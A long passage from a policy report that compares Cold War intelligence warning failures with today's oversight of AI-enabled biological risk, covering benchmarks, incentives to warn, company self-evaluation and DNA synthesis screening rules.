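AI developers have a similar problem with their capability evaluations. Many of these are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum, so the scores no longer distinguish them.

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, shows how a score can lose its meaning even before a test is saturated. Teran reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now do better on it than human experts do in their own specialities. Scores may still have room to rise, so the test is not necessarily saturated. When the first model beat the experts, the result set it apart and was a good reason for concern. Once all the leading developers have such a model, the same result mainly shows that a new model is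 about as good as its competitors.

Computer security offers a clearer case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected security partners. The model saturated the existing tests of finding weaknesses in software, according to Teran. After that, evaluators could learn more from the unknown flaws it discovered in real software than from another high score.

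Developers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, a new benchmark for analysing biological data, included problems that a panel of experts could not solve. Mythos Preview solved 30 per cent of those, so later models have plenty of room to improve. But a score on a new test can't be compared with a score from 2024 unless someone also runs the older models on the new test. Otherwise, a reader can't tell how much of any difference comes from the model and how much from the questions.

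Benchmark saturation resembles the spread of lawful use because high scores become normal among leading models, including any that would give little practical help to someone trying to do harm. Teran considers laboratory trials like the one in Massachusetts much more informative than benchmarks because they test whether good written answers help people do real work.

Evaluators can still use a saturated benchmark to identify models that need less attention, because a new model that does badly on it is probably less capable than the leading ones. Similarly, in the invented example, the machine's absence was still fairly reassuring after lawful use had doubled.

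Several experts told Teran that researchers had produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. If nobody has agreed what score should lead to action, harder questions will give officials a more accurate number, but they still won't know what to do. The vague entries on the MITRE list have the same weakness.

### How people keep lists current

LaLonde and colleagues expected their analysis to become outdated and recommended repeating it at least once a year. An official who followed that advice would have reviewed the list about twice by the time OpenAI announced its experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks.

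NTI uses a shorter interval, aiming to publish a horizon scan, a review of current and expected developments, every six months. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* explains that policymakers who wait for the situation to settle may act on "an already outdated landscape". Each scan draws on published research, company reports and the views of about 10 to 20 experts (21 for the first scan), and a working group comments on the draft.

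For each new scan, NTI invites earlier participants as well as new ones. Inviting people back should make the scans easier to compare, because a change of opinion is less likely to come from a change of panel. It may also preserve the panel's blind spots, though the new members should help reduce them.

Even six months can be too long. The interviews for the first scan took place in late 2025, but NTI didn't publish the scan until March 2026. Teran stopped gathering material for the second scan on 1 April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 8 April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so Teran added a section on models that had appeared after the cut-off. By November, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2.

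The spring scan also shows how frequent reviews can be falsely reassuring. Teran describes most of the changes since the winter review, only a few months earlier, as incremental, and they were, but the change since the MITRE list of February 2024 was large. People who run uplift trials described this as the "boiling frog" problem. A reviewer can reduce it by comparing new findings with the older lists as well as the latest one.

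Cold War agencies revised their indicator lists mainly in response to events. Grabo recalls that the earliest lists treated the Soviet Union, China and their allies as a single bloc. In the 1950s analysts and field commands wrote many separate lists for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, often just for their own use. From the late 1950s the agencies tried to replace these with fewer, jointly agreed lists. After the Soviet Union and China fell out, the agencies kept separate lists for the two countries.

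Grabo thought the most recent crisis was usually the best guide to a country's current methods. But she noticed that every crisis included actions that nobody had put on a list, some of which might never happen again. Analysts who revise a list after each crisis therefore risk preparing for a repeat of the last crisis. She still valued revising lists, because even experienced analysts learned something new each time.

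Reviews at fixed intervals suit technology that spreads gradually, while revision after a crisis suits an adversary that has changed its methods. People who maintain lists for biological weapons can do regular reviews fairly well, because horizon scans and company announcements show how common a technology has become in lawful laboratories. They have far less evidence about changes in an adversary's methods. The fullest evidence about how secret programs work comes from the Soviet Union and Iraq, whose programs predate all of these AI tools, and no weapons program is publicly confirmed to have relied on them. Analysts can therefore keep updating their estimate of how often a sign appears in lawful work, but their estimate for weapons programs still depends largely on evidence from the 1990s.

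## What do analysts and agencies gain or lose by warning?

An analyst who has good evidence and an up-to-date list of indicators must still decide whether to warn anyone, and the decision can affect the analyst's career as well as the country's safety. If the analyst raises an alarm and nothing happens, colleagues remember who raised it, whereas everyone shares the blame for an attack that nobody predicted. A warning that prevents an attack can also look like a false alarm or go unnoticed, because "a non-event attracts no attention", as Grabo put it in 1987.

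The CIA's 2013 primer on surprise lists several fears that make analysts reluctant to warn. They include crying wolf and being wrong, but also upsetting the group's consensus and annoying superiors, which a warning can do whether or not the threat is real.

An analyst can get a reputation for false alarms even when the warnings are correct, because the adversary may postpone the attack. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. A senior German military intelligence officer was secretly warning the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Grabo notes that some of his warnings were correct when he gave them. But after so many apparent false alarms, the French and Dutch disbelieved the final one and failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

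### When it pays to stay quiet

A simple calculation shows how an analyst's interests can differ from the country's. Someone who wants to keep expected losses low should warn when the probability of the threat is higher than this fraction:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The table applies the formula to invented costs.

| Whose costs | False alarm | Miss | Worth warning above |
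|---|---|---|---|
| The country's | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| An analyst's, if everyone would share the blame for a miss | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| An analyst's, just after the agency has been punished for a miss | 1 | 9 | 10% |

In the earlier invented example, a facility that showed two suspicious signs had a 15.5 per cent chance of being illicit. The country would want to be warned about it. The analyst in the second row would say nothing and the one in the third row would warn, although the evidence is the same in all three cases. American agencies were in roughly the position of the analyst in the third row over Iraq in 2002.

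A successful warning makes the problem worse if it looks like a false alarm. The analyst in the second row then pays 1 for every warning, right or wrong, and never has a selfish reason to give one. (Most analysts presumably care about more than their reputations.)

### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union's search for signs of a nuclear attack shows that incentives can also produce too many alarming reports. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. He announced that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would jointly watch for it, in an effort called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

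According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some other countries received their first instructions on RYAN that November. In January 1982 Moscow told them to give it high priority in their annual work plans. A former officer in the Washington station recalled that RYAN took up an inordinate amount of time and that its reports went into daily briefing books for the Soviet leadership.

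A German copy of the KGB's indicator list, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), survives in East German files. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes some of the entries. Officers were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, big blood drives, museums sending away their treasures, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not settle the final version until 1986, and it had 292 items.

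Many of the people who collected reports for RYAN, the Soviet warning system, thought little of it. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. But in *KGB: The Inside Story* (1990), Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew write that stations in effect had to report alarming signs even if their own officers doubted them.

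Officers had reasons to comply. By reporting a full car park, an officer helped to fulfil the work plan and agreed with what the head of the KGB had already said, without having to claim that war was coming. An officer who reported nothing risked looking lazy or complacent. If officers send such reports whether or not they have seen anything unusual, the reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader in Moscow who did not know this could mistake similar reports from several capitals for independent confirmation.

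### Did the reports nearly cause a war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Some historians believe Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

The main official study is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. It concluded that the Soviet fear was probably genuine and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations on "a hair trigger". It also described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more RYAN reports, which made them more anxious.

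Miles disputes most of this. He found no evidence in Warsaw Pact archives that leaders considered either a NATO attack or a first strike of their own during the exercise. The claim that RYAN reports connected the exercise with an attack rests on Gordievsky's testimony. Soviet officials' memoirs describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the dangerous moment of the year and do not mention Able Archer. In July 1981, Andropov had told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

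He also argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers wanted a computer to combine the signs, but a month before the exercise the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, give the computer more importance, citing the board's account of a model with 40,000 weighted factors, which put Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power by 1984.

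Miles's argument about the unfinished computer is one of his weaker ones, because it does not show that leaders ignored what officers were sending by cable. His argument from the archives is stronger, although the KGB's own files remain closed. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* quotes East German records that suggest the anxiety went beyond propaganda. These records are evidence of a general fear of war, which Miles largely accepts, but they do not show that anyone nearly started one. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary history accepts that the Soviet military reacted differently than in earlier years but says the reason "remains unclear". Historians can therefore be fairly confident that RYAN encouraged officers to send poor reports, but they don't know how much those reports influenced the leadership.

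### How American analysts handled the scare

American analysts may have made a different mistake. In May and August 1984 the intelligence agencies told President Reagan they "strongly" believed that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The agencies treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. According to a CIA history, they played down the alert partly because most of the information came from Britain in fragments. The British would not identify Gordievsky, so the Americans could not check how reliable he was.

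The board thought the estimates far too confident. It criticised analysts for explaining away facts that didn't fit and for offering a single answer, and it remarked that "the safest prediction is always that tomorrow will be like today". It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and rate separately how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Under this approach, analysts in 1984 could have called the scare mostly propaganda while telling the president that being wrong would be extremely dangerous.

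If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates were closer to the truth than the board's conclusion, but the board's advice on how to present uncertainty would still be sound. The board admitted that some of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984.

The Soviet alert also shows how much a warning system can miss. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, later described the events in a letter, which the *Editorial Note* reproduces. Soviet air units had secretly stopped flying, but the Americans did not notice for about a week, partly because the pause ran into a Soviet public holiday. Analysts raised a single warning indicator on about 9 November, when the alert was already a week old. Perroots knew of some unusual activity in East Germany and advised his commander to keep watching without raising the readiness of American forces.

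The board praised that decision but said it came from "instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots learned only later that other Soviet units had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known this at the time. A fuller warning might have led the Americans to raise their own alert, which nervous Soviet commanders could have taken as proof of an attack. Grabo had described this danger in general terms in 1987, writing that mobilising may deter an undecided enemy or provoke the strike that everyone fears.

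Perroots spent the next six months telling colleagues about the episode, with little result. He raised it again in January 1989, just before he retired, when he no longer had a career to protect, and the board then took it up.

### The October 1973 war

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies mass on the borders but told the government that war was unlikely. An official inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, issued its first report the following April.

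The Agranat Commission blamed the failure largely on a theory that Israelis call "the concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel and disable the main air bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory came from good intelligence about what Egyptian leaders had believed. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. Israeli analysts kept using the theory for a year after it had stopped being true.

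In April and May 1973, reports of a coming attack led the Israeli army's chief of staff, David Elazar, to raise its readiness at considerable expense. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, judged that war was unlikely, and no war came. The episode made Zeira look wise and alarms look costly, which made it harder for the Israelis to give up the belief that war was unlikely. But they may have drawn the wrong lesson, because historians still disagree about whether Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had seriously considered attacking in May and then postponed the attack.

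By autumn analysts could fit almost anything they saw to the theory. They took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise, and thought Syria was reinforcing its border because it feared Israel. In the first days of October Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass them on to headquarters.

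Grabo wrote that there had probably never been a warning failure in which nobody was right, and that more often than not the minority was right. But when opinions vary widely in a crisis, someone is nearly always going to be right, and people rarely go back to count the lone dissenters who predicted wars that did not happen. Her observation is a good argument for forwarding a dissenting paper, but not for assuming that the dissenter is correct.

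Israel's political leaders had their own reasons to hesitate. Ikani, drawing on the historian Michael Handel, notes that mobilising would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph puts more of the blame on individuals. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), he argues that Zeira let his superiors believe that listening devices inside Egypt were working when he had not switched them on. They were therefore reassured when the devices, which could not have picked anything up, produced no warning. If Bar-Joseph is right, holding the theory less stubbornly would not have been enough to prevent the failure, because the people who might have questioned it were misinformed about what Israel was monitoring.

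In the early hours of 6 October the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from London that a well-placed Egyptian source expected an attack that day. The government began a full mobilisation that morning, but the attack came at about two in the afternoon, several hours earlier than the source had said.

After this miss, the commission called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. It cleared the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility, although they had accepted the same assessment. Many Israelis thought this unfair, and Meir resigned within days. Blaming named officers may make their successors more careful, but it also gives them good reason to warn too often (a move from the second row of the table to the third).

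### Are such failures inevitable?

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel set up more bodies to assess intelligence independently, and military intelligence created a unit to argue against the prevailing view. Despite these changes, Hamas surprised the country again in 2023.

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, would have expected the reforms to disappoint. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from leaders who would not accept what they heard, and less often from analysts or collectors. The evidence before a surprise is almost always ambiguous, and each remedy creates a new problem. If an agency always assumes the worst, it exhausts its forces and its credibility. If it appoints an official critic, people soon treat the critic's objections as a ritual. A more sensitive warning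 system produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive to the next warning. Betts still wanted modest improvements, but he advised governments to prepare for surprise.

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, replied in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that people reach this conclusion because they mostly study failures. He compared failures with successes, including many foiled terrorist plots. In the successes, leaders had specific intelligence about what would happen and were willing to listen to it. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway Atoll next, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them and had his carriers waiting.

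Dahl also found that general warnings about a growing danger were fairly common but seldom led anyone to act. Grabo thought such early, strategic warning was the main job of intelligence, because without it nobody tells collectors where to look and leaders may misread a specific warning when it arrives. Both can be right, because a general warning that does little to persuade a minister may still make collectors more likely to find the specific evidence that will.

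Betts and Dahl disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Betts claimed that governments cannot prevent all surprises and Dahl showed that they can prevent some. Specific warning depends partly on luck, since no agency can be sure of breaking a code or gaining a well-placed defector. In October 1973 the Israelis had a specific warning and leaders who acted on it, but only a few hours to prepare.

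Dahl's argument is harder to apply to a secret weapons program, which may have no target or date. The nearest equivalent to a warning that gives them is an insider's description of particular institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik described the Soviet program's institutes in 1989, and British and American leaders responded within months, as Dahl would predict. Earlier, more general fears about Soviet biology had led to much less action.

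### Scoring forecasts

If analysts shade their judgements to protect themselves, agencies could reward accuracy directly by recording forecasts and scoring them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Analysts get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an analyst thinks an attack has a 20 per cent chance, a forecast of 20 per cent has an expected score of 0.16, where lower is better. Forecasting 0 to avoid raising an alarm gives 0.20, and forecasting 50 per cent to avoid committing either way gives 0.25.

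David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against events in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). In more than nine in ten forecasts, the analysts rated an event that happened as more likely than not, or one that didn't happen as less likely than not. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

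The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on the harder questions and the ones most important to policy. Fear of being blamed for a bold mistake could explain this, but careful people may also hedge when more is at stake. The finding also complicates the common view, drawn from famous disasters, that analysts are too sure of themselves.

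Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, proposed that agencies use such scores in managing people. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), they describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish an agency for missing a threat, then punish it for the false alarm that follows. They wanted agencies to judge how likely something is separately from how bad it would be, much as the American board had recommended in 1990. An agency could then respond to criticism of its latest mistake by showing its whole record.

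Scoring forecasts works poorly for rare catastrophes. If a threat has a 2 per cent chance, an honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.0196 and one who always says zero can expect 0.0200. That difference would be invisible among a few hundred forecasts, even if the threat were what the government most needed to know about. With secret weapons programs, it may also take decades to learn the answer. Nobody could have scored Western forecasts from the 1970s about Soviet biology before 1989. Agencies can score forecasts of smaller events along the way, such as whether a government will admit inspectors, but an analyst who predicts those well may still be wrong about the program.

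### Should warning have its own staff?

Another remedy is to give some analysts no job except warning, as Grabo, who did such work herself, recommended. She wrote that in a crisis, ordinary analysts must keep up with new reports, attend meetings and answer questions, which leaves them little time to examine signs that built up over months. A separate staff also has fewer published opinions to defend, and Grabo noticed that people are reluctant to abandon a view they have already put in print.

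The United States has gradually dismantled this arrangement. The interagency Watch Committee, which had a full-time research staff, closed in 1975. From 1978, a senior official called the National Intelligence Officer for Warning was responsible for warning. Kimmelman (2017), in *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*, reports that the director of national intelligence abolished the post in 2011.

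In *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), John Gentry and Joseph Gordon criticise the idea, which replaced specialist warning staffs, that every analyst should also be a warning analyst. They argue that warning needs its own training and methods, and that when managers reward other work, people neglect a duty that belongs to everybody.

There are serious arguments against a separate warning staff. Analysts who study a country full time know what is normal there, and they may resent alarms raised by outsiders. A warning staff also has to justify its existence, which it can do only by warning. Grabo insisted that constantly presenting the worst case was not part of the job and would destroy the staff's credibility, but she was describing how good warning analysts behave, and a staff would still be tempted to exaggerate.

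The 1984 scare is a small test of whether a separate warning office is useful. In June, between the confident estimates of May and August, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning sent the CIA's director a memorandum that gathered many of the worrying Soviet actions. The director forwarded it to Reagan, who called the events "really scary". The August estimate still repeated the May judgement in almost the same words, but the office had got a dissenting view to the president, as supporters of such offices want. Whether this improved his understanding depends on how frightened the Soviet leaders were, which is disputed.

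### Companies that grade their own models

The large AI developers write their own danger thresholds, run most of the tests, and decide whether a model has crossed the line. A company that reports a dangerous result is worse off immediately, because it may have to delay a release, pay for safeguards or refuse some customers. If it misses a real danger, most of the harm falls on other people. In the formula, this means the company loses less from a miss than the public does, so it will want more evidence before it raises an alarm.

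The companies' critics have pointed to signs of this. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests for the model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. A spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

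Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers often published high scores on dangerous tasks and then declared the model safe without explaining why the scores supported that conclusion. He also thought some of them did too little to bring out a model's full abilities, in which case a test that finds nothing dangerous offers little reassurance.

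Companies can also change their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. The following month Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered some insider threats. About a week later it announced that it was applying that standard for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's public list of revisions, so outsiders could at least see and criticize it.

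Anthropic and OpenAI both risked a false alarm in 2025 by adding safeguards to new models without proof that the safeguards were needed. A developer may also have selfish reasons to do this, since announcing that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous advertises it, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff.

The burden of responding probably matters most. The precautions of 2025 were mainly filters and better security, which let the companies keep selling their models. A company would find it much harder to be honest about an alarm that required it to withhold a profitable model for a year. Israel faced a similar contrast in 1973, when it could watch the border more closely with little disruption, but calling up the reserves meant taking much of the workforce out of the economy.

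Intelligence analysts do not choose what counts as an attack, and if they fail to warn of one, everyone can see the failure when it happens. But a developer that wrongly decides its model is below the threshold may never be found out, because investigators may not be able to tell how much the model helped someone who misused it.

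## Who would see the signs today, and who would act?

Cold War indicator lists depended mostly on evidence that governments gathered themselves, through diplomats, spies, satellites and listening posts. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, a company might notice first, because companies run the AI models and make DNA to order.

Private firms have held important evidence before, such as the British company's records of growth medium sold to Iraq. The German Marshall Fund's *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era* says that much of the data and expertise needed to spot biological threats now lies outside government. Dan Hanfling, a professor of emergency medicine who spoke at the fund's round table, argued that officials, companies and scientists have to build trust before a crisis.

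### Who reports what, and to whom

| Who may notice something first | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Safety frameworks and serious safety incidents | The public; California now, New York from January 2027 |
| Companies that make DNA to order | Flagged orders | Federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Intelligence agencies | Judgements about foreign programs | The president, other officials and committees of Congress |
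| Hospitals and health departments | Unusual outbreaks | National health authorities, which inform the World Health Organization (WHO) |

American rules for AI developers come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, with fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier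 AI*.

These laws mostly concern how developers behave and what their models do. An incident report might reveal that a model had contributed to serious harm, but the laws were not written for reporting suspicious customers. Developers decide for themselves whether to report them. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it may notify law enforcement in egregious cases. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to.

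DNA companies have a more direct route to federal authorities. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on synthetic DNA and RNA, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and recipients who break it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

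A 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders but relied largely on their own assurances that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will check the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Universities have a related duty. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the head of the National Institutes of Health as saying that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research.

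A future president could revise the DNA policy, so its supporters want a statute. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January, and the bill went to the Senate commerce committee. The act would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to the tracking site Policy Soup. Congress had passed neither bill when NTI wrote on 12 November. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and NTI is already asking for a single combined bill early in that Congress.

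Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise the letter. Signing was easy for AI companies because most of the work would fall on DNA companies, but leaders of American DNA companies signed too. Firms that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want their competitors to do the same.

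Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

### Outsiders inside the AI companies

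Under state laws, officials depend on what a developer chooses to examine, and developers have reasons not to look closely. In autumn 2026, two of the largest developers let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the evaluation group METR access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

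A month later, OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors could notice a company explaining away a worrying test result, much as a second team of analysts might have questioned the Iraq estimate. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does, but METR's staff can only argue with the company and then publish. The company still decides whether to release the model. METR's staff are also there by invitation, which makes it harder to predict what would happen after a very damaging report.

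### The centre that was meant to connect the agencies

The United States had an office for bringing together the warning signs of foreign programs. Federal law provides for a National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center to help halt the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would dissolve the Center and cut the staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) by nearly half. ABC News' *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that the Center's functions would move to two other parts of ODNI. ODNI's fact sheet used the milder word "refocusing" and described the organisation as bloated.

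The Center took months to disappear. In April 2026 Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* described it as in its last weeks. The article also reported that the intelligence agencies had begun to reorganise to cover biological threats better, particularly China's rapid progress in biotechnology.

The closure may therefore do less harm than it seems to, since a coordinating office can duplicate specialists' work and may add little once its experts have moved elsewhere. But Gentry and Gordon's objection to abolishing warning staffs applies here, since people tend to neglect a duty that everybody shares. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports critics' complaint that the president is dismantling much of what the government built after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Those reforms were largely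 meant to make agencies share what they knew.

A bill before Congress, described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would require the director of national intelligence to identify which agencies need intelligence on foreign biological threats and send it to them. The bill would also set up a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency shares threat information with leading AI developers. Companies can't recognise a hostile customer by a name that only the government knows, so the government has to share information with them as well as receive it.

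The bill's section on Taiwan is more ambitious and would create a task force to provide "indications and warning" of a Chinese attack, the kind of problem indicator lists were invented for. The biological section is about distributing data, and the committee's summary mentions no comparable task force.

Someone in the White House would also have to receive a biological warning and know what to do with it. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urges the president to restore the White House's capacity on biological threats and update national strategies before the next crisis.

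### AI as a treaty inspector

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no design or timetable. By early December 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a working system.

In late 2025 DiEuliis and colleagues suggested that such a system could search genetic data for signs of engineering, look for patterns in research and trade, and combine health records to help tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one. They think this could deter violations by making discovery more likely. But they warn that it would also "make evident the methods by which violations are typically revealed", which a government could then study. India probably learned from the American protest of 1995 how it had been detected.

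Secrecy would protect the methods but undermine the trust that Trump promised. A country accused on the basis of American software would demand to see the data and reasoning behind the accusation. If the United States refused, the accused government could dismiss the finding as propaganda, as Moscow dismissed the charges about Sverdlovsk. If the United States agreed, it would show every other government how the system worked. Inspectors face a milder version of this problem because an accused government can send its own experts to the same building.

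Under the convention, a laboratory's legality also depends on its purpose, which purchase records and genetic sequences seldom reveal. Software could usually provide only a reason to ask questions, and the convention has no standing body to ask them. If there were such a body, an AI system might help its small staff decide which of many declarations to read closely.

### A channel to Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details.

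A channel like this is most useful for accidents and misunderstandings. If a Chinese company found that criminals had misused its model, Beijing might want Washington to hear about it early, and Washington might want the same for Beijing if an American company's model were misused. The two governments would first have to agree whether a suspicious outbreak or laboratory order counts as an AI incident.

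A faster connection would be much less useful for dealing with a state program. When the American embassy asked about the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1980, it would only have received the false Soviet explanation, tainted meat, sooner. Even so, analysts can later check a false answer against other evidence, as Einsel did with the Soviet case figures.

Unofficial contacts may help where official ones are too formal. Teran reports that American and Chinese experts still discuss biosecurity and AI safety effectively in meetings where nobody speaks for a government. But such contacts can also mislead, as Meselson's did over Sverdlovsk.

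### The warnings before COVID-19

COVID-19 was a public test of whether warnings reach people who can act on them. Doctors were in the position that companies might be in if a case involved AI.

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat about patients with an illness resembling SARS, which had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. The police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading rumours. The WHO, the responsible international body, had already learned of the cases on 31 December, when its office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority.

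People still argue about what some of the other early messages meant. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, emailed the organisation on 31 December to ask about at least seven cases of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, and mentioned that the patients had been isolated. Taiwanese officials later said that any health professional would have understood that the disease might spread between people. The WHO replied that the email did not mention human-to-human transmission. Both accounts are accurate. The email contained only a hint of the danger, and a reader who was busy or reluctant to offend China could easily treat it as a routine enquiry.

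The American record is disputed too. In April 2020 ABC News reported that the National Center for Medical Intelligence, which tracks foreign diseases for the Defense Intelligence Agency, had warned of the outbreak in November 2019. The center's director said no such report existed, and nobody has produced one.

The evidence for warnings in January and February 2020 is better. In March 2020, The Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies had repeatedly described the danger and that officials had struggled to get the president to respond. Trump said that his briefers first raised the virus on 23 January and had not made it sound serious. He restricted travel from China on 31 January. Without the text of the briefings, an outsider can't tell whether the briefers understated the threat or the president discounted it. On Ikani's scale, the first would be an analytical failure and the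 second a political one, and they call for different remedies.

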